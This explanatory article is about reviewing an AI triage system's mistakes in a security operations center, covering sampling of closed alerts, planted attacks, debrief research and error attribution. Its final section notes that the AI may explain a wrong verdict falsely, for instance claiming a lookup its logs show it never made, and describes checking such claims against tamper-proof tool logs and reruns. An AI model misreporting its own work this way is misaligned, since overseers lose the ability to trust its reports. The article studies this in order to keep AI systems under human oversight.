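Replay is harder in a SOC than in a simulated shop. A reputation service may have flagged the outside address since the attack, so the rerun would give the AI information it did not have that night. Using saved results from the original lookups solves most of this problem. But the new rule calls for a lookup that the AI never made, so the team also has to reconstruct the backup settings as they were at the time.

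### Errors that nobody has noticed

A team that reviews only known incidents will get a distorted picture of its AI's errors. Suppose that in a year the AI raises 40 false alarms and wrongly dismisses ten real attacks, and the team learns of all 40 false alarms but only one of the attacks. False alarms will make up 98% of the team's list of errors. The team could easily conclude that the AI is too suspicious and make it less so, which would cause it to miss more attacks.

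To find the other nine, the team has to recheck a random sample of alerts closed as benign, including those that no person reviewed. Many alerts may go unreviewed. Autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in the security company Sophos's managed service, according to PCQuest, which interviewed a Sophos executive.

If a share *p* of closures is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include no errors is

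(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of closures were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A team that correctly rechecks 300 random closures and finds no errors can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit as the full formula.

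| Random closures rechecked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Wrong closures that could remain among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even with a limit of 1%, a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a month could be missing up to 100 attacks. The calculation assumes that the rechecks are always right. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors, the team needs about 375 clean cases to support the same claim.

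If one of the 300 cases turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The team has to report that figure even if it fixes the error, and can't drop the case to claim a clean sample.

A team that rechecks 25 cases a week needs 12 weeks to reach 300. If the vendor updates the AI in week six, the sample will mix results from two versions, so the team should restart the count after any major change. A sample of 300 may also include only a handful of tunnel alerts, too few to show much about the AI's accuracy on them.

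The Sophos executive told PCQuest that reviewing completed investigations matters most in the first 90 to 180 days. That is sensible for a new system, but attackers and software keep changing, so a team should keep reviewing a smaller sample after that.

### Planting attacks

If one "benign" verdict in a million were wrong, as in the earlier base-rate example, a team would have to recheck about three million such verdicts for a 95% chance of finding an error. Seeded cases let the team test analysts without waiting for a real mistake.

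Physicists at LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, inject artificial signals to check that they would notice a real one. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea for SOCs. The tool assembles an attack from network traffic recordings of separate stages, such as scanning for weaknesses, breaking in and contacting the attacker's server. It changes the addresses to fit the organisation's network, replays the traffic past the SOC's sensors and compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

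Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 students, who worked in 63 groups with a university SOC's own software. Each group had 50 minutes to find two attacks, one of which triggered several high-priority alerts and the other only one. For about half the groups, the researchers had switched off 14% of the detection rules, none of them relevant to either attack. Of the 31 groups with fewer distracting alerts, 17 (55%) reported the harder attack, compared with 9 of the other 32 (28%), so the share roughly doubled. The researchers describe the groups with fewer distracting alerts as about three times as likely to report it, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

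The experiment shows that planted attacks can reveal the effect of a fairly small change in a SOC. It doesn't measure overreliance, because the students saw no AI verdicts. They also knew there would be at least one attack, which would make most people more alert than on an ordinary shift.

To test for overreliance, a SOC needs attacks that its AI gets wrong. It could run many planted attacks through the AI and keep the ones it labels "benign". These errors would be more realistic than Bono's reversed verdicts, since the AI would really have made them. The SOC also needs to track how often analysts accept correct verdicts, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

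Someone outside the shift should keep a list of the planted cases and step in before an analyst disconnects a working server. The team should also keep these cases out of the AI's training data and the dashboard's error record. At two planted errors a week, the team would have 20 after ten weeks. If analysts caught 11 of them, the catch rate would be 55%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 77%. A team therefore shouldn't draw strong conclusions from one bad month, or rank individual analysts on a few cases each.

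### Evidence from human teams

The US Army devised after-action reviews, also called debriefs, to assess training exercises. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples. On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results.

They translate these figures into improvements of 25% and 21%, which are easy to misread. The percentages match the rise in rank that the effect sizes imply. With a debrief, a typical team would move from the middle of the ranking to above about 75% of teams that had none. That is a substantial gain, but it doesn't mean a SOC would catch 25% more attacks.

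Only six of the 46 samples came from real work, although their average effect was similar (0.56). Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so some of the benefit may reflect differences between the groups.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies, using a broader set of training outcomes. Objective records of performance consistently made debriefs more effective. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between debriefs with and without aids such as video, but only six of their samples clearly had no such aids. Keiser and Arthur's result supports showing the team the AI's log, though a list of database queries is harder to follow than a video.

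The two analyses also differ on facilitators. In the earlier one, debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without (0.75 and 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that participant-led debriefs worked especially well with objective records. A SOC with good logs can probably start holding retrospectives without hiring a facilitator.

This research concerns people learning to do their own tasks better. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) examined 91 studies and found that technology was common but mostly played a supporting role. The research leaves open whether a debrief also helps people judge a machine's decisions.

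### Reviewing an AI's decisions

Khanna and colleagues tested this directly with After-Action Review for AI. A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's goal. For each decision, the facilitator then goes over what should have happened, and the participant identifies what did happen, explains why, and writes down a lesson. Finally, the participant draws general lessons from all the decisions.

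The participants, who knew the domain, looked for faults in an AI that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Everyone could see the game and a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, but only one group used the review procedure. That group found more faults and located them more precisely. On average, its members were almost six times as likely to find a given fault. Because both groups had the same information, the difference probably came from the procedure.

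Earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues suggest why the procedure helps. Participants said it organised their thoughts and helped them reason logically about the AI. With one type of explanation, they could also show that some of the AI's predictions were false.

The experiment is the best available evidence for joint retrospectives, but a SOC may not see as large an effect. The game AI chose its moves by searching possible futures, and the explanation showed that search. A language model's written reasoning less reliably shows how it reached a verdict.

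Finding an AI's faults in a review also doesn't guarantee that an analyst will handle its later verdicts well. An analyst who can list five of the AI's weaknesses might still accept a wrong verdict at the end of a night shift, or become so suspicious that they overturn correct ones. Khanna and colleagues measured how well people found faults, so their results can't show whether either happens.

A proposal called After-Action Explanation, described in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a joint review. Gu and colleagues built a test environment in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an AI construct a house together. Afterwards, the person can replay synchronised videos from both points of view and ask GPT-4 about the AI's behaviour. For example, if the AI kept chopping wood when there was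 already plenty, the person could ask which phase of its plan the AI was in. Gu and colleagues describe a study that would compare people with and without the tool over three rounds of building, but they had not run it.

### Measuring later reliance

Researchers would have to follow analysts over time to find out whether retrospectives reduce overreliance, but they seldom follow participants this way in trials of AI advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of an algorithm.

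They separate the effect of first using an algorithm from the effect of getting used to it:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose an AI raises the share of alerts that analysts judge correctly by 8 percentage points on first use, but months of habitual use reduce that gain by 5 points. A trial that reported only the total gain of 3 points would hide the decline that retrospectives should prevent. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost access to the algorithm with people who never had it. In a SOC, this comparison could show whether analysts have lost the ability to investigate alone.

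One proposed trial has people start and stop using an algorithm at different times, while some always use it and others never do. A security operations center could test retrospectives similarly by introducing them shift by shift in random order and planting correct and incorrect AI verdicts throughout. If retrospectives work, analysts on shifts that have begun them should accept fewer incorrect verdicts without rejecting more correct ones.

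Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, but retrospectives lead to new rules and prompts. The SOC would have to hold those changes back until the trial ended, or it could mistake a better AI for more careful analysts. They also assume that one person's use of the algorithm doesn't affect another person's decisions, but analysts on different shifts talk to each other.

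### Hindsight, blame and time

Everyone at the retrospective knows that the 2 a.m. transfer was a theft, so the destination looks like an obvious clue. To limit this hindsight bias, the team could give the original case file to an analyst who doesn't know the outcome, mixed in with files on several real backups. If that analyst also clears the transfer after a reasonable investigation, the clue was less obvious than it now seems. Reviewing some correctly closed cases at every meeting also helps, because people can't then assume that each case contains a mistake.

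Blame is another obstacle. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a review as a debrief only if its main purpose was learning, so their results don't apply to meetings that managers use to judge staff. They also cite research showing that people share less information when they think an evaluation could harm them. In *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, AHRQ, a US health agency, advises teams to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals for what did not.

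In the 2 a.m. case, the team needs to know that A opened no evidence in order to find a remedy, so it can record that fact but leave it out of A's performance review. Each alert can still have a named owner, whose duty would be to help explain a mistake. A manager who saw deliberate misconduct could deal with it separately.

The meetings can be short. The average debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis lasted about 18 minutes, and longer sessions were not noticeably more effective. For five analysts, a weekly meeting of that length takes 1.5 hours of staff time. One of the university's analysts estimated 15 minutes per ticket, so rechecking 25 randomly chosen closed tickets takes another 6.25 hours. The total is about one working day a week, not counting time spent testing changes. A small SOC could recheck five tickets a week instead, but it would need more than a year to recheck 300.

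### Blaming the wrong part of the system

Even people who want to learn from a failure may correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and the other how many for attack. Players divided five aircraft between the two tasks over up to seven decisions, and saw their final score at the end.

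The timing of defence affected the score more than the timing of attack. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh infer from this behaviour that players blamed the wrong decisions. They did not analyse the players' own explanations, and they identify the best strategy from the scores in the experiment. Some players may have had another reason for delaying their attack.

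A SOC could make the same mistake if one AI agent gathers evidence and another gives the verdict. The team might see a wrong verdict and rewrite the second agent's prompt, even though the first agent never looked up the destination. Canale and Soulis found that forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step of a failed run lowered its score by 17.1 points, which suggests that the final action is often a poor place to intervene.

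In a retrospective, a team can review a log of decisions and replay a case with one thing changed, neither of which the players in the naval game did. The team could rerun the 2 a.m. case once with the destination added to the evidence and once with a new prompt for the verdict agent. If the added evidence corrects the verdict and the new prompt doesn't, the team should change how the first agent gathers evidence.

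### The AI's account of its own mistake

When asked why it cleared the transfer, the AI may give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Gu and colleagues describe a study in which a language model used a robot's log files to explain the robot's behaviour. The explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

A team should therefore begin with the logged tool calls. If the AI's explanation is that it confirmed the backup destination, but the log contains no such lookup, the explanation is false. This check works only if the log is complete and unaltered. The Sophos executive recommends sending security logs to storage that attackers can't change, and the AI's records need the same protection.

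Tool calls show what information the AI received, but not how much each fact influenced the verdict. The team can test the AI's explanation by rerunning the case. If the explanation is that the hour was decisive, the team can change 2 a.m. to 4 p.m., leave everything else alone and run the case several times. If the verdict stays "benign" every time, the hour probably wasn't decisive, and a rule about night-time transfers would be unlikely to prevent the next mistake.
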